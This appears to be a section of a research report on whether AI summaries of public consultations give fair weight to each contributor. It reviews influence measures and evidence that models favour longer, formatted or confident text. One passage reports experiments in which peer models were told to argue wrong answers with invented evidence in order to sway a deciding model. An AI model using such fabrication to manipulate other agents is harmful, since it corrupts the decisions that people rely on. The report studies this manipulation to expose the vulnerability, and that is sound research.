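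Two political theorists, Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, objected that the ideal favours people who have learned to argue in a particular way. In a passage from "Against Deliberation" (1997) quoted by Levine, a scholar of civic studies, Sanders observes that some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in "rational, reasonable terms", and so seem to be better democrats. Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) distinguishes being shut out of a discussion from taking part without getting a proper hearing, which she calls internal exclusion. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains that internal exclusion occurs when unstated expectations about proper speech reduce the weight of what some participants say. Schäfer and Merkel (2023), in *Emancipation Against All Odds?*, note that accent and vocabulary can have the same effect. Schools and universities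 teach the favoured style, so judging an argument by its form rewards educated people.

Sanders also argued, more pessimistically, that good arguments cannot defeat prejudice because it does not take the form of a bad argument, and that listeners may ignore some people however skilfully they speak. If so, helping Ben to write like Anna would not be enough when a reader also discounts him for his name or job.

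One reply is that reasons do not have to come in any particular style. Ben's "my kids cross there" is personal and cites no evidence, but it is still a reason for a lower limit. Chambers reads Young as making this point, which would mean that Young corrects the ideal more than she rejects it. Levine replies that powerful people also benefit when nobody demands reasons, since an autocrat can then say "because I said so". Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, argues that both supporters and critics misread the theory when they treat the ideal speech situation as a practice to implement.

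In the 21 deliberative polls described earlier, groups did not routinely move towards the views of their advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues distinguish two ways discussion changes minds: social pressure and weighing the merits. They expect social pressure to favour the advantaged, but see no obvious reason why weighing the merits should. Their results suggest that good design can limit social pressure, but a council's inbox has no such safeguards.

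These replies address the objection that asking for reasons is unfair in itself, but whoever judges the reasons may still be influenced by how they are presented. In the Europolis research mentioned earlier, working-class participants had reasons for their views but still scored lower on an index of deliberative quality. A model told to look for good reasoning could produce a similar gap.

### Fishkin's trilemma

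James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polls, argues that three democratic goals conflict with one another. Political equality means that everyone's voice or vote counts the same, participation means that as many people as possible take part, and deliberation means that they think the issue through. Tessler and colleagues give three examples. A mass vote achieves equality and participation but involves little deliberation. An online forum can have participation and deliberation, but organised interests may dominate it. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation but is hard to run with very large groups.

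Tessler and colleagues hope that AI can ease this conflict, because a model can read far more reasoned opinions than a human mediator. A council that invites everyone to comment and asks for reasons has participation and some deliberation, but equality also depends largely on how the synthesizer treats the comments. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, doubts that the Habermas Machine provides much deliberation, because it confines people to writing and rating opinions in private and overemphasizes agreement.

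### A test that most positions can accept

Experiments on language models cannot settle which of these standards is right. They can show whether a contributor's influence changes when only the writing style changes. Let $c_i$ be person $i$'s contribution and $c_i'$ a rewritten version with the same stance and reasons. With everyone else's contributions held fixed, the invariance standard is

$$\text{influence}(c_i) = \text{influence}(c_i')$$

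Anna should have as much influence with her 20-word version as with her 300-word one. She is one person either way, and cutting the text does not change what she knows about buses or how much a delay would hurt her. Her reasons are also the same, so someone who weights by reasons should treat the two versions equally. Young's request that listeners not judge a claim by how it is said has almost the same implication. Tessler and colleagues ask for something similar when they require a reward model to be equally accurate for everyone, including people who struggle to express their views.

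The standard is deliberately weak, so failing the test is evidence of unfairness. Passing it is not enough to make a synthesis fair, because a synthesizer that ignored all five comments and always recommended 30 would pass.

One objection to this test is that clarity carries information. If Carla's comment were so garbled that a reader could be only 70% sure she wanted 20, it would be reasonable to count it as weaker support, and a clear rewrite should increase her influence. This is a good objection to some versions of the test, because such a rewrite removes real doubt about what Carla wants as well as changing her style. A fair test should use only versions of a comment from which careful readers recover the same stance and reasons.

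People who favor giving more weight to knowledgeable contributors may object that confidence is part of what a person is saying. "The bus will certainly be late" and "the bus may be late" express different degrees of belief, and the difference matters on a factual question if people's confidence tracks their accuracy. This objection is persuasive when someone with a good record gives an explicit probability, but much less so when a stranger just sounds sure.

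They might also use fluency as a rough sign of competence when nothing better is available. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they judged public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call Mill's scheme unacceptable, and would let power vary with moral competence only if it can be measured in a publicly defensible way. A synthesizer that gave fluent comments more weight would come close to Mill's scheme without anyone having announced it.

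Followers of Young could raise the opposite objection, because the test depends on separating what people say from how they say it. Rewriting Ben's comment as "Pedestrian safety supports a lower limit" keeps his stance and perhaps his reason, but drops the fact that the pedestrians are his children, so it should count as a change of content. Treating spelling, grammar and padding as style is easier to defend than treating anger or a personal story that way.

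## How can one person's influence on a synthesis be measured?

Suppose Anna's neighbours complain that the council's summary follows her plan because she wrote so much more than they did. The easiest checks compare the finished summary with each comment, which measures coverage. To measure influence, the council has to change the comments and run the synthesizer again, which takes more work. Only a test that rewrites Anna's comment without changing her opinion can show whether the summary follows her plan because of how much she wrote.

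### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. A program called an embedding model turns any text into a list of fixed length, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

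To audit Canada's AI consultation, Mahajan scored each contributor with

$$c(i) = \max_j \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of person $i$'s contribution and $s_j$ is the embedding of sentence $j$ in the synthesis. Only the best match counts. If Ben's comment has a cosine of 0.7 with "The most common wish is for a 20 limit, for safety" and 0.4 with the sentence about the other two residents, his score is 0.7.

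Mahajan counts people as excluded if they score more than one standard deviation below the average. This threshold moves with the scores, so almost any summary will exclude somebody. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would exclude about 16% of people no matter how good the summary was. The Canadian figures were close to that, at 15.3% and 16.9%. The method is therefore better for identifying the people a summary covers least than for counting how many it leaves out.

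A low score can also be misleading. In Mahajan's example, someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement. The two texts are only moderately similar, but the summary arguably includes the point. Individual scores also depend on the embedding model. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, the rank correlations with the original scores were between 0.665 and 0.857.

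Text length can by itself change the cosine similarity between embeddings of a person's text and the summary, which makes it a problematic measure of influence. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and to their first 150. With the embedding model BGE, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 for the short versions to 0.612 for the long ones. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. The longer versions also contain more content, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length, and it compared comments with each other rather than with a summary. But it shows that long texts can score as similar with one embedding model and not with another.

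Length can also lower the score. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, study what happens when a model blends many sentences into one embedding. Suppose a text has $k$ sentences, the average cosine between them is $r$, and the text's embedding points in the direction of their average. Their theorem then implies that the average cosine between the whole text and its own sentences is

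$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 1 for a single sentence and 0.74 for ten. A synthesis that copied Dev's only sentence word for word would match him perfectly, but copying one of Anna's ten sentences would give a match of only about 0.74 with her whole comment. Real models do not simply average sentences, but when Gao and colleagues tested one on groups of ten, the more varied groups drifted further from their own sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

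The position of a point within a comment also affects the score. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, found that adding irrelevant text at the start of a document, or removing text from the start, reduced its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than the same change at the end. An opening paragraph of thanks could therefore lower Anna's score.

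Some evidence suggests that length matters less. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports no strong correlation between a text's length and any single number in its embedding, and concludes that length alone is unlikely to change the cosine similarity much. That result comes from one embedding model, and weak correlations in many numbers could still add up.

Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, a council should check its own scores. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts only with others of similar length, and running a placebo test that replaces each text with a random one of the same length. The council could run a similar test by scoring comments about a different street against the Mill Road summary. If the long comments score higher than the short ones, length is inflating the scores.

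### Tracing claims

A more transparent method is to list the claims in each contribution and count how many survive:

$$\text{survival}(i) = \frac{\text{claims by } i \text{ that appear in the synthesis}}{\text{claims by } i}$$

Anna claims that the limit should be 20 in school hours only, that an all-day limit would slow the number 7 bus, and that nobody would enforce it at night. One of these three claims appears in the summary that begins "The most common wish is for a 20 limit", and two appear in the summary that adopts her plan, so her survival rate rises from 33% to 67%. Dev's only claim appears in the first summary but, on a strict reading, not in the second, so his survival rate falls from 100% to 0%.

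This captures the difference between the two summaries, but dividing by the number of claims a person made lowers the score of anyone who gives many reasons. Anna gets only 33% from a summary that reports her proposal accurately, because she gave more reasons than it had room for. If the council counted surviving claims without dividing, people who made many claims would look dominant instead. A plain count also treats "one resident would confine it to school hours" and "residents favour a 20 limit during school hours" as the same success for Anna, although her neighbours are complaining about the difference between them. Whoever traces the claims has to record how much support the synthesis attributes to each one.

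Language models can do much of this measurement. *CIG* (2026), whose method is designed for group discussions, has a model extract up to 30 self-contained claims per turn, each with the speaker's name attached. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* prompts a model to list the opinions in the source texts, label how the summary covers each one, and check whether the summary implies agreement where opinions were split. Mahajan counts the key phrases that survive, which takes less computation, but this method matches word stems, so a good paraphrase can count as a loss.

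Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, trace claims from the summary back to the source documents. They split the summary into sentences that each state one fact. A second model then estimates the probability that each document entails each fact, meaning that the fact must be true if the document is. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities across all the facts. Several documents can cover the same fact, so a summary does not need to repeat a popular point to be fair to everyone who made it.

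Li and colleagues split the summary because differences in sentence length could otherwise skew the results. The length of the source documents may still skew them, because the method divides long documents into chunks of 100 words and keeps the best-matching chunk. Anna's 300 words would get three chances to match, while Dev's three words would get one.

### Asking contributors

The council could also show people the summary and ask whether it represents them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, six people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented them and compared it with another summary of the same question. People can recognise a faithful paraphrase that an embedding model would score poorly. General-purpose language models are not a good substitute for human raters, because their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's.

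The main weakness of asking residents whether they like a summary is that vague text pleases almost everyone. All five residents might accept "Residents want a safe road that works for the whole community." *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in policy discussions between AI agents acting on behalf of simulated people. When the agents wrote a policy in ordinary prose, the simulated people were readily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. The researchers got more disagreement by making the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Real residents may be harder to please, but a council would learn more by asking them to choose between two summaries than by asking whether they like one.

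Contributors also cannot know what the summary would have contained without their input. In the small-group research described earlier, members underrated the influence of dissenting women who had changed the members' minds. A contributor's rating is therefore good evidence of whether the summary covers their views, but poor evidence of how much they influenced it.

### Checking that large groups get a place

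A short synthesis has to leave some views out. Justified representation, an idea from the mathematical study of voting, offers a rule for which groups should be included. If $n$ people share $k$ places on a list, any group of at least $n/k$ people who agree deserves at least one item that it supports.

More exactly, let $u_i(q)$ be how much person $i$ likes item $q$. A list $W$ fails if some group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people could point to an alternative $q$ that every one of them likes more than any of them likes anything on the list:

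$$\min_{i \in S} u_i(q) > \max_{i \in S}\, \max_{w \in W} u_i(w)$$

Suppose the Mill Road summary has room for two proposals and lists "20 in school hours" and "keep 30". With $n = 5$ residents and $k = 2$ places, there are $n/k = 2.5$ residents per place, so a group needs at least three people to deserve one. Ben, Carla and Dev all strongly prefer "20 all day" to both listed proposals, so the list fails. The degree of failure, $\alpha$, is the size of the largest dissatisfied group divided by $n/k$, which here is 3/2.5 = 1.2. A list passes if $\alpha$ is below 1, as it would be if Ewa were the only dissatisfied resident ($\alpha$ = 1/2.5 = 0.4).

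*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used this standard to audit the questions that deliberative polls put to expert panels. In each of 12 sessions, participants proposed 48 to 293 questions, and a moderator chose a list of 7 to 11. The researchers compared the moderators' lists with random ones, with lists of new questions that GPT-4o wrote to summarise all the proposals, and with the best lists that an optimisation program could find among participants' own questions. They ran GPT-4o 100 times per session and shuffled the proposals each time.

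| Source of the list | Sessions that failed, out of 12 | Range of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 12 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
| Moderator | 6 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| GPT-4o (average) | 3 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Optimisation program | 0 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

GPT-4o's average list beat the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. This is encouraging evidence from real deliberations, but nobody asked the participants what they thought of the lists. Instead, De and colleagues inferred how much each person would like a question from the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the question the person had proposed. If text length affects embeddings, it could therefore affect the audit.

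The standard also has little to do with individuals. Once every large group is represented, Anna's plan could fill all the remaining places without violating the standard. If the synthesis is a single consensus statement, $k = 1$ and only a unanimous group has a claim to representation, so almost any statement passes.

### Removing one contribution

A high coverage score doesn't show whether Anna's comment shaped the summary or merely agreed with it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a model to write a statement from sources that support the statement. If the synthesizer misread Ewa's remark about late buses as a call for slower traffic, her comment would have caused a sentence that it doesn't support.

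Leave-one-out removal looks for causes by applying the earlier definition of influence directly: the council runs the synthesizer with and without Anna's comment. Since language models usually choose words partly at random, two runs on identical comments would also differ, so the council has to subtract that ordinary variation:

$$\text{influence}(i) \approx \overline{\text{distance}}\,(\text{with } i,\ \text{without } i) - \overline{\text{distance}}\,(\text{with } i,\ \text{with } i \text{ again})$$

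The bars mean averages over repeated runs. Results can vary between runs because of the scoring as well as the writing. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) used one model call to summarise Amazon reviews and another to score the summaries. About 53% of the random variation came from the summarising and 47% from the scoring, so they averaged four scores for each summary.

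Another version of the method avoids rewriting the summary. *AttriBoT* (2024) keeps the original text $R$ and calculates how much less likely the model would be to produce it without source $s_i$:

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

where $Q$ is the instruction and $C$ is the full set of sources. This removes the randomness of writing a new summary each time, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also shows only that the old summary has become less likely, and not what the model would write in its place.

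Both versions need at least one extra run per contributor, so a consultation with 600 respondents takes at least 601 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use fewer runs by removing random sets of sources and fitting a simple model that estimates the effect of each source. In one of their examples, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This method assumes that most statements depend on only a few sources. That was true of the news and encyclopedia articles they tested, but if 200 residents make the same claim, its appearance in the synthesis might not depend on any one of them.

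A more serious problem is that leave-one-out removal can miss the influence of people who agree. If only Ben and Carla had written in, both asking for a 20 limit so that children can cross safely, either comment alone would produce the same summary as the two together. Both people would score about zero, although their comments produced the entire summary. Ye and Yoganarasimhan give a similar example with duplicate documents and point out that discarding everything with a score of zero would leave nothing of value.

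### Shapley values

The Shapley value handles agreement better because it considers every smaller group that a person could join. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Let $v(S)$ be how far the synthesis moves when the synthesizer receives only the comments in $S$, measured from the text it would write with no comments at all. Person $i$'s Shapley value is then

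$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

A person's Shapley value is how much further the synthesis moves when their input is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding contributors one at a time.

In an example with invented scores for three people, Anna (A), Ben (B) and Carla (C), Anna's comment alone moves the synthesis 6 points, and Ben's or Carla's alone moves it 2. Anna's comment with either of the others moves it 7, Ben's and Carla's together move it 4, and all three move it 8. The three comments can be added in six different orders.

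| Order of arrival | Anna adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out removal gives Anna 8 − 4 = 4, and gives Ben and Carla 8 − 7 = 1 each. Those scores add up to 6, so 2 of the 8 points are not assigned to anyone. The Shapley values add up to 8. If Ben and Carla were the only contributors and their identical comments moved the synthesis 2 points, whether one or both were included, leave-one-out removal would give them 0 each and the Shapley value would give them 1 each.

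The meaning of these numbers depends on $v$, which here measures how far the synthesis moved but not in which direction. The synthesis moves 8 points with Anna and 4 without her. The two summaries could be just 4 points apart if they moved in the same direction, or 12 if they moved in opposite directions, but the calculation would credit her with the same amount either way. A council that cares about one proposal should define $v$ as the support that the synthesis attributes to that proposal. Ye and Yoganarasimhan define $v$ as a model's rating of how informative the summary is, because they aim to pay people who write useful reviews. A comment that pulled the summary towards a mistake could influence it a lot but add little to that rating.

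Exact Shapley values also quickly become unaffordable, because the synthesizer has to summarize all $2^n - 1$ possible combinations of $n$ comments. Eight reviews required 255 summaries and about $1.30 in fees, but 30 comments would require more than a billion summaries. Analysts can instead sample random orderings of the comments or use Ye and Yoganarasimhan's faster method, which groups documents with similar embeddings, calculates a value for each group and divides it equally among the members. That may work for deciding how much to pay reviewers, but it would be a bad way to study the effect of style. If a polished comment and a clumsy one made the same point and were grouped together, the method would assume they had equal influence.

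Even exact values do not show whether the neighbours' complaint is justified, because Anna's 5 points might come from her 300 words or from having a different proposal and more reasons. Fifty residents who make the same request would each get a small value because they share the credit, even if the summary gives their request the prominence it deserves.

### Rewriting one contribution

Removing Anna's comment takes away her stance, reasons and prose all at once. A rewriting test changes only the prose, for example by giving the synthesizer a 300-word version of her comment in some runs and a 20-word version in others.

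The experimenter should choose the version at random, or try every version in the same set of comments, so that style has no connection with what people want. Shuffling the order of the comments keeps a position near the top from passing for an effect of style. Repeated runs are necessary because one pair of summaries might differ by chance. Averaged over $N$ sets of comments, the effect of length is

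$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\big(\bar{y}_g^{\,\text{long}} - \bar{y}_g^{\,\text{short}}\big)$$

where $\bar{y}_g$ is the average prominence of the rewritten person's position in the syntheses of set $g$. A synthesizer that met the invariance standard from the previous section would have a $\Delta$ of zero for every style.

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have rewritten real people's contributions in this way and fed them to a model that merges them in one step. The closest is an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which AI agents represented simulated people in 5,947 budget discussions. The researchers randomly told each agent to write between about 5 and 100 words per message. They also varied how cooperative and analytical each agent was, whether it stated its preferences in numbers, when it spoke and which model it ran on. They then measured how close the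 final budget was to the one each simulated person wanted.

Agents told to write more had more influence, as did less cooperative agents and those that spoke later. Analytical agents had no more or less influence than those that told personal stories. That closeness score measures coverage, but random assignment means that the average differences are effects of the instructions. The results are good evidence that writing more can increase an agent's influence in a discussion between AI agents. They do not isolate the effect of style, because an agent with 100 words can make more arguments than an agent with 5, and the other agents can reply to them.

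### What a full test would look like

Researchers could measure one person's influence using the 3,000 opinions that people wrote for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, split into 150 separate sets of 20. In each set, they would pick one person and prepare six versions of that person's opinion: the original, a light paraphrase, a short version, a long one with no new reasons, a more confident one, and one with spelling and grammar mistakes. The other 19 opinions would stay the same.

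The light paraphrase is a control, since any rewriting might have an effect, whatever the style. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) includes a similar control in a study of online discussions. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) shows a way to produce the other versions. It has a language model write abstracts in different styles, such as cautious or visionary, from the content of a research paper. Dialect would need more care. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that in an existing collection of paired texts in African American English and "standard" American English, the texts also differ in vocabulary and formality, so a difference in results between paired texts might not be due to dialect.

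Readers who do not know which version of the target's comment the synthesizer received would score how prominently the synthesis presents the target's position, from 0 if it is absent to 10 if it appears as the group's main view. They would use the same list of the target's stance and reasons for every version, taken from the original comment. Comparing the synthesis with each rewritten version by embedding would be a mistake, because changing the comment's length could change the score even if the synthesis stayed the same. Some targets should hold a view that nobody else in the set shares, because a view that many others share will probably appear whatever the target's style, and the test could miss an effect.

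The number of sets depends on how noisy the results are. For a comparison of two styles,

$$N = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma_g^2 + \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, $\sigma_g$ is how much the true effect varies between sets, $\sigma_r$ is how much the score varies between runs, and $R$ is the number of runs per version. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, $(z_1 + z_2)^2$ is 7.84. Suppose a pilot gave $\sigma_g = 1$ and $\sigma_r = 2$, and half a point was worth detecting. The test would then need 283 sets with one run per version, 82 with five runs or 57 with ten.

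Comparing four styles with the paraphrase creates four chances of a false alarm. Using a stricter significance level of 1.25% to account for this raises the number of sets needed with five runs from 82 to 116, which is still within the 150 available. The whole test would take 3,480 syntheses, which is affordable, but people would also have to check 580 rewritten opinions, which is probably harder.

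Language models may change an opinion when they rewrite it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay about whether money leads to happiness took a neutral position 69% more often than people who wrote without one. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) shows that models also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. If the long version of Anna's comment also sounded more confident, an effect that the test attributed to length might be due to confidence.

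A good check is to give each version to readers who have not seen the others and ask them to write down its stance and reasons. The researchers would keep a rewrite only if the answers matched those for the original. This should be feasible, since three annotators checked 540 revisions for *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* with high agreement. But they checked only whether each revision stayed on topic and followed its instructions, which is easier than deciding whether it preserves every reason. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims had changed. The researchers should therefore report results both for all the rewrites that most readers accepted and for only those that every reader accepted. Confidence is easier to check automatically. In *From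 'May' to 'Is'*, a model's judgements of which text sounded more certain matched people's judgements as closely as people's matched each other's.

The test also needs a human baseline, since a council that stops using the model will have people write the summary instead. Consultation analysts would summarise some of the same sets. Each analyst would see only one version of a set, because reading Anna's 300-word comment would affect how they judged her 20-word one. The analysts' results would vary more than the model's, so the baseline should focus on one contrast, such as long against short comments. In the audit of expert questions, GPT-4o failed in three of 12 cases and the human moderators failed in six. Without the moderators' scores, GPT-4o's result would have looked poor. If long comments gained half a point with the model and a full point with the analysts, Anna's neighbours would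 be better off with the model.

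## Do models favour longer, more confident or better-written text when the content is held fixed?

Researchers have run parts of that test on models doing other jobs. In some experiments, a model reads several answers to a question and chooses one. In others, it judges which of two texts is better. Most of this work uses questions with right answers, which makes mistakes easy to count but also makes the task unlike summarising what five residents want.

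### One long wrong answer among five

The experiment that most resembles a synthesis is in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026). One model read answers from five peer models and gave a final answer. Some of its instructions would also suit a synthesizer, such as a request to turn everyone's input into "a single, coherent conclusion". The researchers told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer and let them make up evidence, while the rest tried to answer correctly. They shuffled the five answers so that an answer's position could not explain the results.

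To test whether the babble hypothesis about human groups also holds for models, they had one peer argue for the wrong answer at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the others wrote one sentence each. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The same model played the decider and all five peers. The wrong peer's three-paragraph arguments were roughly four to six times as long as its one-sentence arguments.

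The clearest results come from BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In one question, a man throws a bottle at a bartender who refused to serve him, and the model has to say who started the fight. This passage gives enough information to answer, but some don't, and the right response to those is that nobody can tell. The table gives the percentage of questions the deciding model got right. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which a second peer also argued for the wrong answer.

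| BBQ questions | Model | One wrong peer, one sentence | One wrong peer, three paragraphs | Two wrong peers, one sentence each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, answer settled | 7B | 77.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Gender, answer settled | 14B | 81.4 | 71.9 | 65.1 |
| Race, answer settled | 7B | 85.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Race, answer settled | 14B | 91.4 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Gender, answer open | 7B | 97.9 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
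| Gender, answer open | 14B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Race, answer open | 7B | 94.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Race, answer open | 14B | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 |

The longer argument lowered the smaller model's score by 3 to 4 points on every kind of question. It lowered the larger model's score by 9 to 10 points when the passage settled the answer, but hardly lowered it otherwise.

The last column compares the effect of length with the effect of adding another person. On settled questions, stretching one wrong answer to three paragraphs did a little more than half as much damage to the larger model's answers as adding a second wrong peer. For the smaller model, it did roughly 90% as much damage as a second wrong peer on the gender questions and 120% as much on the race questions. If the same were true of opinions, writing more could help Anna's view about half as much as an extra neighbour who agreed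 with her, or about as much, depending on the model.

Accuracy also fell steadily as the wrong peer wrote more. On settled gender questions, the larger model's accuracy was 81.4% when the peer wrote 53 words on average, 79.8% at 76 words, 77.5% at 117 words and 71.9% at 254 words. When the researchers asked for one paragraph instead of five sentences, the peer wrote 111 words and accuracy was 77.2%, so the number of words seems to matter more than the layout.

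The effect was small on the other two benchmarks Ko and colleagues used. These were MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and MetaTool, which tests whether a model can decide if it needs a software tool and which one. The change from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered scores by 0.3 to 2.7 points. Some of these differences could easily be chance, since the one point each model lost on the social science questions is only two questions out of 200.

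The bigger problem is that the study didn't hold the content fixed. The wrong peer wrote a new argument for each length, so a three-paragraph argument could include more invented evidence than a one-sentence one. In one example from the appendix, the deciding model adopted a five-sentence claim that a passage gave too little information, although several peers had given the correct answer in one sentence. Ko and colleagues conclude from this case that verbosity alone can override facts, but their design can't show this because the long answer also contained more argument.

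### Stronger writers and claims of authority

The same team tested whether better-written arguments have more influence by changing which model wrote them. The decider saw the text but not which model had written it. With three wrong peers, the 7B model got 75.0% of BBQ questions right when the peers were 7B models and 69.7% when they were 14B models. The 14B model got 78.9% right with three wrong 7B peers and 69.4% with three wrong 14B peers.

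With a single wrong peer, which is closer to Anna's position, the differences were much smaller. Replacing a 7B peer with a 14B one lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 88.9% to 87.2% and the larger model's from 93.0% to 92.3%. A single GPT-4o peer lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 84.4%. Stronger models probably produce better arguments as well as better sentences, so even these differences are probably not due to style alone.

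On exam and tool questions, three 14B Qwen peers misled the 7B Qwen model more than the same number of GPT-4o peers did, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. Ko and colleagues suggest that text is more persuasive to a model when it resembles the output of the model's own family.

To test rhetoric, they told three wrong peers to use one of Aristotle's appeals: to credibility, by posing as an experienced expert; to logic, by citing data and evidence; or to emotion, with vivid language. These instructions changed the length of the answers by only about five words. They did not lower the smaller model's accuracy further, and sometimes raised it slightly. The larger model did worse in every MMLU-Pro category when the peers appealed to credibility or logic. On BBQ, all three appeals lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the passage left the answer open, but had no effect when the passage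 settled it.

This is the reverse of length's effect on the same model, which is puzzling if both effects reflect a general tendency to favour impressive text. The difference may be partly because the length test used one wrong peer and the rhetoric test used three. Three wrong peers using no special rhetoric had already cut the larger model's accuracy on settled questions to 40% for gender and 48% for race, so most of the answers that rhetoric could have changed may already have been wrong.

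The comparison may also understate the effect of claiming authority. Some of the standard instructions already told wrong peers to sound authoritative, so the baseline included some of what the credibility condition was meant to add. The credentials were also made up, whereas a resident who writes "As a transport engineer" may well be one.

### Length and formatting when models judge text

AI developers often use a language model to grade the output of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. These judges have long had a reputation for favouring long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work by Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers of comparable quality.

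The usual statistical correction treats length as a separate cause of winning. In simplified form, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B + \beta\,\Delta L)}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two answers, $\Delta L$ is how much longer A is, and $\beta$ is how strongly the judge favours length. Analysts estimate these numbers from many comparisons and then recalculate the result with the length term removed. If two answers are equally good and $\beta\,\Delta L$ is 0.8, the longer one wins 69% of the time before the correction and 50% after it. When Dubois and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, their ranking of chatbots agreed better with a ranking based on human votes. But if an answer is long because it includes something useful, the correction can remove credit for that too.

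A more direct method is to pad an answer and see whether the judge picks the padded version. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. To test formatting, the study used pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (with headings, bullet points and bold type). Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it picked the other.

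| Judge | Preference for longer text | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Claude chose the shorter answer more often, but only by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. When Soumik instead cut answers short so that they were incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So GPT-4o and Claude still favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful.

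The preference for markdown was stronger and more common. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In a consultation, an organisation that submits a document with headings and bullet points might therefore gain an advantage over residents who type into a text box.

In *AudioJudge* (2025), models judged spoken answers, and every model preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. Those answers could still have differed in content, so this is weaker evidence about padding than Soumik's test. Together, the two results suggest that a preference for length is common but not universal, so a council would have to test the particular model it uses.

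### Hedging and dialect

LLM judges apparently favour plain statements, made without saying how sure the writer is. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers containing phrases that expressed certainty or uncertainty. They penalised expressions of uncertainty more heavily than expressions of certainty. "A 20 limit would make the road safer" might therefore do better than both "I think a 20 limit might help" and "I am absolutely certain that a 20 limit would help".

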